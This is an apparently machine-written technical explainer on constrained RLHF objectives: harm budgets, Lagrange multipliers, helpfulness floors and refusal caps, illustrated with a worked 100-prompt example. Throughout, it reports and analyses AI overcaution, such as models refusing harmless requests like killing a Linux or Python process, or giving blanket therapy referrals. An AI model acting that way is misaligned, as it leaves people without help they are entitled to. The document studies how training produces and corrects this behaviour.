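# Helpfulness floors and refusal penalties in constrained preference training

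## How a limit on harm can be met by refusing

In preference training, developers adjust an already fluent language model toward the answers people prefer. They usually want the model to be helpful, but also to withhold help from someone planning, say, a robbery. Constrained preference training combines these aims by maximizing helpfulness while keeping a measure of harm under a fixed limit, called the harm budget. Because a refusal almost never counts as harmful, a model can stay within its budget by refusing requests that deserve an answer. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. The opposite error, harmful compliance, is giving substantive help with a request that deserves none.

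Helpfulness floors and refusal penalties are among the remedies that change the training objective or its data so that needless refusal is no longer advantageous. All of these remedies encourage the model to answer more often. They can also make it answer harmful requests more often, depending on how the objective weighs an answer against a refusal.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

The usual method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores more highly.

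The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The standard version rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that ties scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that a person picks the higher-scoring answer. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. The scale therefore has no natural zero, which is a problem when someone wants to set a limit on it.

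Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers also keep the language model close to where it started. They subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the best policy under this objective, which multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If β is 0.5 and answering a prompt scores 1 more than refusing it, the odds of answering rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A starting model that answers half the time would then answer 88% of the time, but one that answers 1% of the time would reach only 7%. A model that learned to refuse in earlier training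 can therefore keep refusing even when the reward favours answering.

### The Safe RLHF objective

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. An answer that sets out a plan ranks higher than a refusal on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings train the cost model C, whose output rises with harm.

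The safety labels set the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone leave undefined. For each answer, the team added the term −log σ(s · C(x, y)) to the usual comparison loss, where s is +1 if the answer is labelled harmful and −1 if it is labelled harmless. Training on this term pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

Ideally every single answer would satisfy C(x, y) ≤ 0. This is a pointwise constraint, and Dai and colleagues considered it hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They settled for the average:

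maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ b

The KL penalty applies as before. The limit b was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this formulation as the standard constrained objective, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from it with the KL term written in. A limit on the average is weaker than a limit on each answer, because answers that score far below zero can offset some that score above it.

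To solve the problem, the method folds the constraint into the reward. Training maximizes E[R] − λ · (E[C] − b), where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier, the price of one unit of cost. After each update of the language model the algorithm adjusts the price:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − b)

The team used a step size α of 0.04 in the later rounds. At that step size, with λ at 1, an average cost 2 above the limit raises λ to 1.08, and an average cost 2 below the limit lowers it to 0.92. The size of the step grows with λ, so the same violation raises a high multiplier faster than a low one.

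Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, uses a simpler additive rule in training models that read both images and text:

λ_new = λ + η · (average cost − b), held between 0 and a maximum

Han set η to 0.5 and the maximum to 10. In one run with a loose harm budget of 0.20, the multiplier peaked at 0.98, then fell back to zero once the model had met the budget. It stayed at zero from step 53 on, so the limit no longer affected training.

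### Why refusal is cheap

A refusal contains no instructions that anyone could misuse, so a cost model that scores answers will rate it low in harm on every prompt, harmful or not. Refusing also takes little skill because the same refusal can be used for any prompt, whereas good answers to a tax question and a chemistry question have almost nothing in common.

Developers encountered this problem before anyone had put a formal limit into RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models at Anthropic on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Early in the project, many of these models gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question. For instance, they recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

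They attributed the problem to over-optimizing harmlessness and under-optimizing helpfulness during training. They reasoned that a model could probably score well on the adversarial prompts just by replying with something like "I can't answer that", which only requires learning to recognize harmful requests. Consistent with this, the model's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

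Bai and colleagues' method of collecting data made the problem worse. Crowdworkers in the harmlessness task picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed the model what to avoid but little about how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they planned to collect new data in which crowdworkers would choose the best reply.

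Their setup had a mixed reward and no harm budget, so the pull toward refusal does not depend on the constraint. A budget changes the form of that pull because it sets exactly how much harm the model may cause, while optimization determines where that harm occurs.

### A worked example

Take 100 prompts. Sixty are ordinary, such as a request for a recipe. Twenty are lookalike prompts, harmless requests whose wording or topic resembles a harmful one: how to kill a Linux process, for example. Twenty are harmful. Answering any prompt earns a helpfulness of 1 and refusing earns 0. The scores look like this:

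| Kind of prompt | Number | Helpfulness of an answer | Cost of an answer | Helpfulness and cost of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Lookalike | 20 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 and 0 |
| Harmful | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

The 0.4 is an error by the cost model, since answering a lookalike prompt does no harm. The helpfulness of 1 for harmful prompts is deliberate and follows Dai and colleagues, whose annotators ranked helpfulness without regard to harm. The example simplifies the real method by leaving out the KL penalty and the negative costs that Safe RLHF assigns to safe answers.

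If the limit on average cost is 0, the model can't give any answer with a cost above 0. It does best by answering the 60 ordinary prompts and refusing the rest, which gives an average helpfulness of 0.60 but means over-refusing all 20 lookalike prompts.

Now raise the limit to 0.05. Across 100 prompts that allows a total cost of 5. A lookalike answer buys one unit of helpfulness for 0.4 and a harmful answer buys the same unit for 1, so the best policy spends the whole allowance on lookalikes. It answers 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 of them on average, which one can read as answering each with a probability of 62.5%. Average helpfulness rises to 0.725. Looser limits continue the pattern:

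| Limit on average cost | Lookalikes answered | Harmful prompts answered | Average helpfulness | Multiplier at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.5 or more |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.725 | 2.5 |
| 0.08 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | between 1 and 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 2 | 0.82 | 1 |

The last column comes from comparing each answer with a refusal. An answer is worth 1 − λ · cost and a refusal is worth 0. Ordinary prompts are therefore worth answering at any λ, lookalikes when λ is below 2.5, and harmful prompts when λ is below 1.

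A limit of 0.08 gives the ideal outcome here, but only someone who already knew the size of the cost model's error could choose it. At 0.10, all of the extra helpfulness comes from harmful compliance, but it would look like an improvement to anyone who measured only average helpfulness.

Han's additive rule, with a limit of 0.05 and a model that adapts perfectly after every step, illustrates how training would arrive at the 12.5. The model begins by answering everything, at an average cost of 0.28, so λ rises by 0.115 a step. After 9 steps λ passes 1 and the model starts refusing harmful prompts. The average cost drops to 0.08 and λ rises by only 0.015 a step, so it takes another 98 steps to exceed 2.5. The model then refuses every lookalike as well, the cost falls to 0, and λ drops by 0.025 a step until the model starts answering lookalikes again. From then on it answers all 20 in five steps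 out of eight and none in the other three, which averages 12.5 even though no single version of the model answers 12.5.

A KL penalty softens these jumps by making the probability of answering change gradually with λ, but it does not remove the difficulty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the multiplier method guarantees the constraint only on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is impractical. It instead proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while expected cost exceeds the limit.

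### Where over-refusal comes from

A model that refuses all 100 prompts has an average cost of 0 and satisfies every limit in the table. Its helpfulness is also 0, though, and the objective rewards every answer that fits within the limit, so blanket refusal is never the best policy in the example. Dai and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, while the model's helpfulness rating from human judges rose by 364 Elo points (a scale built from head-to-head comparisons). Those prompts centred on safety topics and adversarial attacks, however, so the rise is weak evidence about harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

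If blanket refusal is not optimal, over-refusal must have another cause, such as the cost model's error in the example. If the 0.4 were corrected to 0, a limit of 0 would let the model answer all 80 harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones. A smaller error can cause more refusals when the limit is strict. If the cost model gave even ordinary answers a cost of 0.01, the model could meet a limit of 0 only by refusing everything.

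Some scoring error is normal. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models misclassified about one answer in seven as safe or unsafe. Part of the error may depend on which text the scorer judges. Han never asks the scorer whether the prompt is harmful, because in Han's view scorers flag too many benign requests and a reward based on the prompt "would push toward refusing everything". Some designs also add caution on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the average cost with an inflated upper confidence bound. If that bound were 0.03 above the average in the example, a nominal limit of 0.05 would work like one of 0.02. The model would answer 5 lookalikes instead of 12.5, and helpfulness would fall to 0.65.

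An oversized multiplier produces the same symptom even when the limit is generous. With a limit of 0.08 the model could answer every lookalike, but if λ is 4, each of those answers is worth 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the model refuses them all. The multiplier can overshoot because it reacts to past violations and takes time to come down, and it can stay high because a biased scorer still registers a violation that has ended. When Dai and colleagues replaced the multiplier with fixed weights, training with high weights of 5, 10 and 100 on the cost over-optimized harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness.

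Training may also stop short of the optimum. For a model that answers a prompt with probability p, the learning signal toward answering is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, roughly 25 times weaker. A model that learned to refuse early, as Bai and colleagues' models seem to have done, will therefore unlearn it slowly. The effect is stronger under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. If all the samples are near-identical refusals, there is almost nothing to compare. The multiplier does not reveal the problem, because a half-trained model that refuses every lookalike and 15 of the ordinary prompts has a cost of 0, even though its helpfulness is 0.45.

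It is difficult to tell these causes apart in a finished model. Lambert lists over-refusal among the common signs of over-optimization in early chat models, and says that which training errors produce such failures is an open question. Deployment may contribute as much as training in some cases. Lambert argues that when Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined in 2023 to explain how to kill Python processes on a server, the system prompt and other settings contributed to the refusal, along with training. He adds that such refusals have since become less prominent.

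Remedies for needless refusal change the constraints, the scorers, the reward or the training data. A helpfulness floor requires average helpfulness to stay above a stated value, as in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026). A refusal cap limits how often, or with what probability, the model may refuse harmless prompts. Calibration corrects the scorers so that their averages match the true rates. A refusal penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each needless refusal, or adds an equal bonus for answering. OpenAI's safe-completion training scores how safe and how useful the answer is, so a careful partial answer can score higher than a refusal. Developers can also add harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests to the training data, so that the model learns to tell them apart.

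## Requiring a minimum average helpfulness

A helpfulness floor sets a minimum average helpfulness, so a model that refuses too often violates a constraint. A harm budget alone sets no such minimum.

### Two ways to write the floor

Let h be the floor, with b still the harm budget, R the helpfulness reward and C the cost. Developers can put the floor beside the budget:

maximize E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[C] ≤ b and E[R] ≥ h

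They can also drop the budget and make the model as safe as the floor allows:

maximize −E[C] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[R] ≥ h

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) studies a general problem that includes both. Some scores enter the objective with fixed weights, and others must reach a minimum. A harm budget is a minimum on the safety score −C.

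Adding a helpfulness floor alongside the budget does less than it seems to, because the objective already favors as much helpfulness as the budget permits. Without the KL penalty, the best policy within the budget would meet the floor if any policy could. The floor matters in this form only because the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, where it may refuse often. A floor has more effect when it measures something different from the objective, such as helpfulness on harmless prompts alone.

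Maximizing safety subject to a minimum average helpfulness h sets no upper limit on harm. Training makes the model as harmless as it can be while still reaching h, but if h is too high, the model can still do a lot of harm.

### The policy that results

With both constraints in place, the Lagrangian is

E[R] − λ · (E[C] − b) + μ · (E[R] − h) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier on the harm budget and μ ≥ 0 is the multiplier on the floor. For fixed multipliers the terms λb and μh are constants, so each response has a combined score S = (1 + μ)R − λC. When safety is the objective and there is no budget, the combined score is S = μR − C.

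The best policy has the same form as for a single reward, with S in place of r:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(S(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. Taking logarithms gives S = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives

E[S] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The maximum is therefore at π = π*.

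The multiplier μ sets how much extra weight helpfulness gets. Han's additive rule can adjust it, with the shortfall in place of the excess cost:

μ_new = max(0, μ + η · (h − average helpfulness))

If the best policy exceeds the floor, μ ends at zero. The starting model in the earlier example answers a prompt 1% of the time and, with β = 0.5 and a score gap of 1, reaches only 7%. If the prompt is harmless and answering it has zero cost, μ = 2 raises the odds of answering to e⁶, or about 400, times those of the starting model, and the model answers 80% of the time. A floor can thus undo a tendency to refuse that the KL penalty would preserve. But the same μ also applies to harmful prompts, where only the cost term discourages the model from answering.

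Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, developers can also train on the two scores one after the other. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* for a model that maximizes reward while meeting a minimum safety score, and show that the order doesn't change the exact optimum. By the same algebra, a team could further train a safety-trained model for helpfulness, with a KL penalty of strength β/μ relative to that model.

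### When no policy can meet the floor

Results of this kind usually require Slater's condition, which means that some policy satisfies all the constraints with some margin. Wachi and colleagues point out that such a policy is easy to obtain for a safety constraint alone if usefulness can be ignored, because the model can refuse anything potentially unsafe. A helpfulness floor rules that policy out, so when a floor is combined with a budget, the same policy has to satisfy both with some margin.

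In the 100-prompt example (60 ordinary, 20 lookalike and 20 harmful), a budget of 0.05 limits average helpfulness to 0.725, so no policy can also meet a floor of 0.80. Training would still run, but if both multipliers follow the additive rule with the same step size and no KL penalty, both grow without bound. The model then answers about 19 of the 20 lookalikes on average, which gives a helpfulness of 0.79, below the floor, and a cost of 0.076, over the budget.

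Capping the multipliers changes this outcome, because the choice of caps determines which constraint the model violates. If λ is capped at 10 and μ is uncapped, the model answers every lookalike and exceeds the budget. If only μ is capped, the model stays within the budget but misses the floor.

For a floor without a budget, Latham and Moharrami, in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, give a test that developers can run before training. Choose the most helpful available response to every prompt, take the average estimated helpfulness, and subtract an allowance for estimation error. If the result exceeds the floor, the floor is achievable. The room to spare also bounds the multiplier:

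μ ≤ (best objective without the floor − objective of the most helpful policy) / room to spare

In the example, the most helpful policy answers everything, with an average cost of 0.28, and refusing everything has a cost of 0. The bound on μ is 0.28 / 0.20 = 1.4 for a floor of 0.80 and 0.28 / 0.05 = 5.6 for a floor of 0.95. Using such a bound as the maximum for μ is safer than picking an arbitrary number.

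### Finding the multipliers

Since the best policy has a known form for any multipliers, developers can search over the multipliers alone. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses this to reduce a problem with one safety constraint to a search for a single number. A floor beside a budget requires two. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive the function to minimize for any number of constraints. In the notation used here it is

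D(λ, μ) = β · E_x[ log E_ref[exp(S/β)] ] + λb − μh

where E_ref averages over the starting model's responses. The function is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Its slope in μ equals the reweighted model's average helpfulness minus h, which is negative while the model falls short, so the search raises μ.

This method lets a team sample responses from the starting model once, score them, and reuse the scores to try out many floors. The team then trains the language model once, with the multipliers fixed. Huang and colleagues illustrated the calculation with a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 prompts and 128 responses per prompt. However, the method depends on what the starting model produces. If that model answers a prompt 1% of the time, 128 samples contain about one answer, which is little to base an estimate on.

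The more common approach, used in Safe RLHF, updates the model and the multipliers together. Li and colleagues use a small example to show why this may never converge. If one player adjusts x to maximize xy while the other adjusts y to minimize it, simultaneous gradient steps make the pair spiral outward around the solution. They therefore add a prediction of the next gradient to each update. They prove that the last policy, not only the average over training, then converges to the optimum if training can choose any probability distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove that it converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

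In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on example conversations while requiring minimum average scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They minimized the loss on the example responses, with no KL penalty, and enforced the two floors with a logarithmic barrier instead of learned multipliers.

If the average score exceeds its minimum by a margin m, the barrier is −t · log(m), which grows steeply as m approaches zero. A logarithm is undefined for negative numbers, so below m = t² the barrier continues as a straight line. With k constraints, its slope acts as a multiplier:

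implied multiplier = t / (k · max(m, t²))

Training gradually lowers t from 1 to 0.000001. With two floors and t at 0.01, a floor that the model clears by 0.5 has a multiplier of 0.01, while a violated floor has a multiplier of 50. A satisfied floor therefore loses its influence without any learned update to its multiplier.

Dhillon and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B with reward models trained on Bai and colleagues' comparisons. They also trained models by the minimax method, in which the multipliers adapt during training as in Safe RLHF. The table shows the loss on held-out conversations, where lower is better:

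| Helpfulness floor | Harmlessness floor | Loss with minimax | Loss with log barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

Ordinary fine-tuning without floors reached 0.805. The barrier and minimax methods both met the floors, but the minimax models overshot them and lost more task performance. The differences between the methods are at most 0.008, which is small compared with the loss's standard deviation of 0.3. Dhillon and colleagues also found that minimax training is extremely sensitive to the learning rate, which is perhaps a better reason to prefer the barrier method. However, they have no proof that the barrier method converges for a language model.

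Another experiment constrained the average length of responses, which a program can count exactly, and the average fell within the required range every time. For a range of 50 to 75 tokens, it was 64.4. The method can evidently enforce an average when the score is reliable. The helpfulness experiment measured reward scores and loss, so it doesn't show whether the floor reduced over-refusal.

### What theory guarantees

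A floor on a learned score is only as good as the score. Latham and Moharrami work out how estimation error carries over to the constraint when the developer has a fixed set of human comparisons. Suppose the estimated helpfulness of any response is wrong by at most ε. After T steps of their search for the multiplier, with high probability,

shortfall below the floor ≤ ε + L · M / (T + 1)

Here M is the largest value allowed for the multiplier, and L bounds how fast average helpfulness changes as the multiplier changes. More computation shrinks the second term but not ε, which shrinks only with better data. With good coverage, halving ε takes about four times as many comparisons. A stricter version of the method raises the floor by ε before solving. True average helpfulness then reaches the original floor, but this worsens the objective by an amount that grows with M · ε.

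The proof assumes that rewards are linear in features known in advance and that the starting model gives every possible response a nonzero probability. It also assumes that some policy exceeds the floor by some margin and that the developer can compute averages over prompts and responses exactly. Latham and Moharrami call this last assumption substantial for unrestricted text. Their guarantee covers the average over a fixed distribution of prompts. It doesn't extend to individual prompts or to users whose prompts differ from that distribution.

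They also ran a simulation that maximized safety above a helpfulness floor, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with about 74,000 training comparisons and 7,000 test comparisons. For each prompt the policy chose between the two responses in the dataset, so the simulation involved no training of a language model. They set the floor 70% of the way from the starting policy's average helpfulness to the average from always choosing the more helpful response:

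| Learned score | Starting policy, training data | Final policy, training data | Final policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |
| Helpfulness (floor: −0.6473) | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |

The final policy missed the floor by 0.0006 on the training data but met it on the test data, and safety also improved. These results are encouraging about the optimization, but the floor and the evaluation both relied on the same kind of learned score. Latham and Moharrami caution that these scores don't measure true welfare. The simulation also used a heuristic step size and an averaged multiplier, neither of which the theorem covers.

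### Choosing the level of the floor

The floor of −0.6473 has no meaning by itself, because the reward scale has no natural zero. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, doesn't change which responses the reward model predicts people will choose. Suppose one reward model gives answers 1.5 and refusals 0.5, and another gives them 4.5 and 3.5. Both predict the same human choices, but a floor of 3 is impossible to meet under the first, while a model that refuses everything meets it under the second.

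An absolute floor therefore needs a fixed zero point. One way to set it is to subtract the score of a standard refusal to the same prompt, which gives refusals a helpfulness of 0, as in the 100-prompt example. Another is to collect labels of acceptable and unacceptable helpfulness, much as Dai and colleagues used safety labels to fix the zero of their cost scale. Comparing answers to different prompts would also help by putting the prompts on a common scale, but a constant shared by all prompts would remain undetermined. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for such comparisons on the ground that they improve reward models.

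Developers can instead set the floor relative to the starting model:

E_π[R] − E_ref[R] ≥ Δ

When the floor is set relative to the starting model, any amount added to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels out. Huang and colleagues write their safety constraints this way and show how to convert a margin into an absolute threshold by adding the starting model's average. Latham and Moharrami stress that the relative floor is still a different constraint, because the average it requires depends on the starting model. In the 100-prompt example, a gain of 0.20 over a starting model at 0.50 means reaching 0.70, which the model can do with harmless answers alone. The same gain over a starting model at 0.75 means reaching 0.95, which requires answering 15 harmful prompts. If the starting model answers everything, even Δ = 0 requires answering every harmful prompt.

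Setting the floor at a share of the available gain, as in the 70% simulation, also makes the zero point irrelevant. This approach has a similar weakness, because the most helpful policy answers harmful prompts too. If helpfulness starts at 0.60, a floor 70% of the way to 1.00 is 0.88, which the model can reach only by answering at least eight harmful prompts.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) sets the floor on a probability instead of a reward. The trained model's response must beat a comparison model's on a secondary preference, such as helpfulness, at least a stated share of the time. A floor of 0.5 means "at least as good as the comparison model", whatever the reward scale. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that an algorithm with such adjustable lower bounds matched or surpassed its baselines on real datasets, but leaves a rigorous theory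 to future work. The choice of comparison model also matters, since a model that refuses most harmless prompts resembling harmful ones is easy to match on helpfulness.

Developers can estimate a sensible floor on any scale from a sample of prompts labelled harmless or harmful. They would score good answers to the harmless prompts and refusals of the harmful ones, then set the floor slightly below the average score.

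### The floor in the 100-prompt example

Suppose training minimizes average cost subject to a floor on helpfulness averaged over all 100 prompts, without a KL penalty. An answer is then worth μ − cost and a refusal is worth 0. The model answers the cheapest prompts first:

| Floor | Ordinary answered | Lookalikes answered | Harmful answered | Average cost | Multiplier μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
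| 0.60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 0.13 | 1 |

With a floor of 0.80, the model answers every harmless prompt and refuses every harmful one. The harm budget could produce the same result only at 0.08, a value that depends on the size of the cost model's error. The floor is less sensitive to that error. If the cost model rated lookalike answers at 0.7 instead of 0.4, a floor of 0.80 would still give the same result, because the cost model would still rate those answers lower than answers to harmful prompts.

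The effect of a floor depends on the mix of prompts. At 0.85, answering every harmless prompt is not enough, and the model must also answer five harmful ones. At 0.80, it must answer ten harmful prompts if the batch contains 30 harmful and only 70 harmless ones. Adding a harm budget of 0.08 would prevent this, but in the original mix only one policy satisfies both a floor of 0.80 and a budget of 0.08, and it does so with no slack. Slater's condition therefore fails at the setting a developer would want. Lowering the floor to 0.79 restores some slack but allows the model to refuse one lookalike.

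Averaging helpfulness over only the 80 harmless prompts stops the floor from pushing the model to answer harmful ones. The model can meet even a floor of 1.00 while refusing every harmful prompt. This requires reliable labels for which prompts are harmless. If the objective still rewards helpfulness on all prompts, it will keep favouring harmful answers whenever the budget allows them.

Even when the average covers only harmless prompts, better answers to some can offset refusals of others. Suppose the model can raise its score on an ordinary prompt from 1 to 4/3 by writing a more polished answer. Sixty such answers earn 80 points, as many as 80 plain ones. The model can then refuse all 20 lookalikes and still average 0.80 over all prompts, or 1.00 over the harmless ones. Training would favour this policy because refusing the lookalikes lowers the average cost from 0.08 to 0.

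Reward models make such offsets plausible because the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't limit how high a score can go. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues that these scores don't necessarily reflect how much people value an answer. In its example, training on raw scores makes a marginally better version of an already good answer about ten times more likely relative to the original. The paper transforms the reward so that gains count almost fully below a reference score and very little above it. By default, the reference is at the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses. Under the function log σ(r − r_ref), for example, moving from 4 points below the reference to 2 points below adds 1.89, while moving from 2 points above to 4 points above adds only 0.11.

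Dhillon and colleagues mention a simpler option: requiring a stated share of responses to reach a minimum score. Each response then counts as 1 or 0, so a superb answer counts no more than an adequate one. If the share is 95%, the model must answer 76 of the 80 harmless prompts adequately. The four refusals could cover every question about medication doses or be scattered across topics, and the floor would be satisfied either way.

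## Capping refusals of harmless prompts

A refusal cap limits how often the model refuses harmless prompts, regardless of how a reward model scores its answers. Developers pair it with a limit on harmful compliance:

maximize E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E_harmful[h(x, y)] ≤ ε_h and E_harmless[f(x, y)] ≤ ε_r

Here h is 1 if the response gives substantive help with a harmful request, f is 1 if the response is a refusal, and both are otherwise 0. Each average covers only the prompts with that label. Han's objective has this form, with both limits set to 10% and labels supplied with the data.

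Both limits are rates, so unlike a helpfulness floor, they don't depend on the scale or zero point of a reward model. But a poor answer satisfies the cap as well as a good one, so answer quality depends on the rest of the objective.

### Separate limits on the 100 prompts

If both limits are 5% in the 100-prompt example, the model may refuse at most 4 of the 80 harmless prompts and answer at most 1 of the 20 harmful ones. A model that answers every harmless prompt and refuses every harmful one is strictly below both limits, so Slater's condition holds, which it did not with the floor of 0.80 and the budget of 0.08.

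Much of this improvement comes from separating the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Suppose the harm limit covered all 100 prompts, with an average cost of at most 0.05, and the cost model wrongly assigned a cost of 0.4 to each lookalike answer. To stay under the refusal cap, the model would have to answer at least 16 lookalikes, for a total cost of 6.4, but the harm limit allows a total cost of only 5, so no policy could meet both limits. When the harm limit covers only harmful prompts, lookalike answers don't count toward it, so the cost model's error on them has no effect.

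Like a floor, a cap matters only when something, such as the KL penalty, keeps the model refusing harmless prompts.

Developers can also treat harmful and benign prompts differently without capping refusals. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) prioritizes safety in the reward for harmful prompts. For benign prompts, it takes the minimum over scores, so a safe but useless response can't earn a high reward. It applies the KL penalty only to benign prompts. This design needs the same labels as a cap but doesn't let the developer set a limit on the refusal rate.

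### Errors in the labels

With separate limits, the cost model no longer has to judge whether answering a lookalike prompt is harmful. The label on the prompt settles that question, so mistakes in the labels now do the damage. The table shows what 5% limits imply when five labels are wrong:

| Labels | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80 | 20 | The model can answer all harmless prompts and refuse all harmful ones |
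| 5 lookalikes labelled harmful | 75 | 25 | The model must refuse at least 3.75 lookalikes on average |
| 5 harmful prompts labelled harmless | 85 | 15 | The model must answer at least 0.75 harmful prompts on average |

In the second row, the harm limit allows 1.25 answers among the 25 prompts labelled harmful. Even if all of those answers go to the mislabelled lookalikes, the model refuses the other 3.75 lookalikes. The measured refusal rate on harmless prompts would be zero, while the true rate would be at least 4.7%. In the third row, the cap allows 4.25 refusals, so the model can't refuse all five mislabelled prompts. If the objective rewards helpfulness on every prompt, the model will answer all five, and none of those answers will appear in the measured rate of harmful compliance.

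Correct labels don't guarantee success either, because a deployed model receives only the prompt. Suppose it can't distinguish the 20 lookalikes from the 20 harmful prompts and answers all of them with the same probability q. It then complies with harmful prompts at rate q, which must be at most 0.05. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts is (1 − q)/4, which is within 5% only if q is at least 0.80. A model can therefore meet both limits only if it can distinguish most lookalikes from harmful requests.

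### What an average can hide

A limit on average harm lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model's responses to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of 0, although the second response is unsafe.

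The method replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). A very safe response then counts as 0 and can't offset an unsafe one, so the average in the example becomes 2.5. Because the rectified costs are never negative, their average is zero only if every response satisfies C ≤ 0, so the constraint on the average becomes a constraint on each response.

No policy can satisfy that constraint with a margin, so Slater's condition fails. Peng and colleagues therefore use a penalty weight that only rises:

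λ_new = min(λ + α · average of max(C, 0), λ_max)

All prompts share the same weight, λ. In each batch, the algorithm optimizes safe responses only for helpfulness. For unsafe responses, it weighs reward against cost in a ratio of 1 to λ.

To test for safety compensation, the team selected prompts on which the starting model, Alpaca-7B, had an average cost below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with Safe RLHF's average constraint did not improve safety further, whereas the rectified version reduced the number of unsafe responses. In their training comparisons, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end under the average constraint, compared with a few under the rectified one.

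They also compared finished models. The cost model judged responses to test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and GPT-4o judged responses to a different set, made up largely of unsafe and controversial instructions:

| Starting model | Method | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
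| Alpaca-7B | Stepwise alignment | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified costs | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Stepwise alignment | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Rectified costs | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

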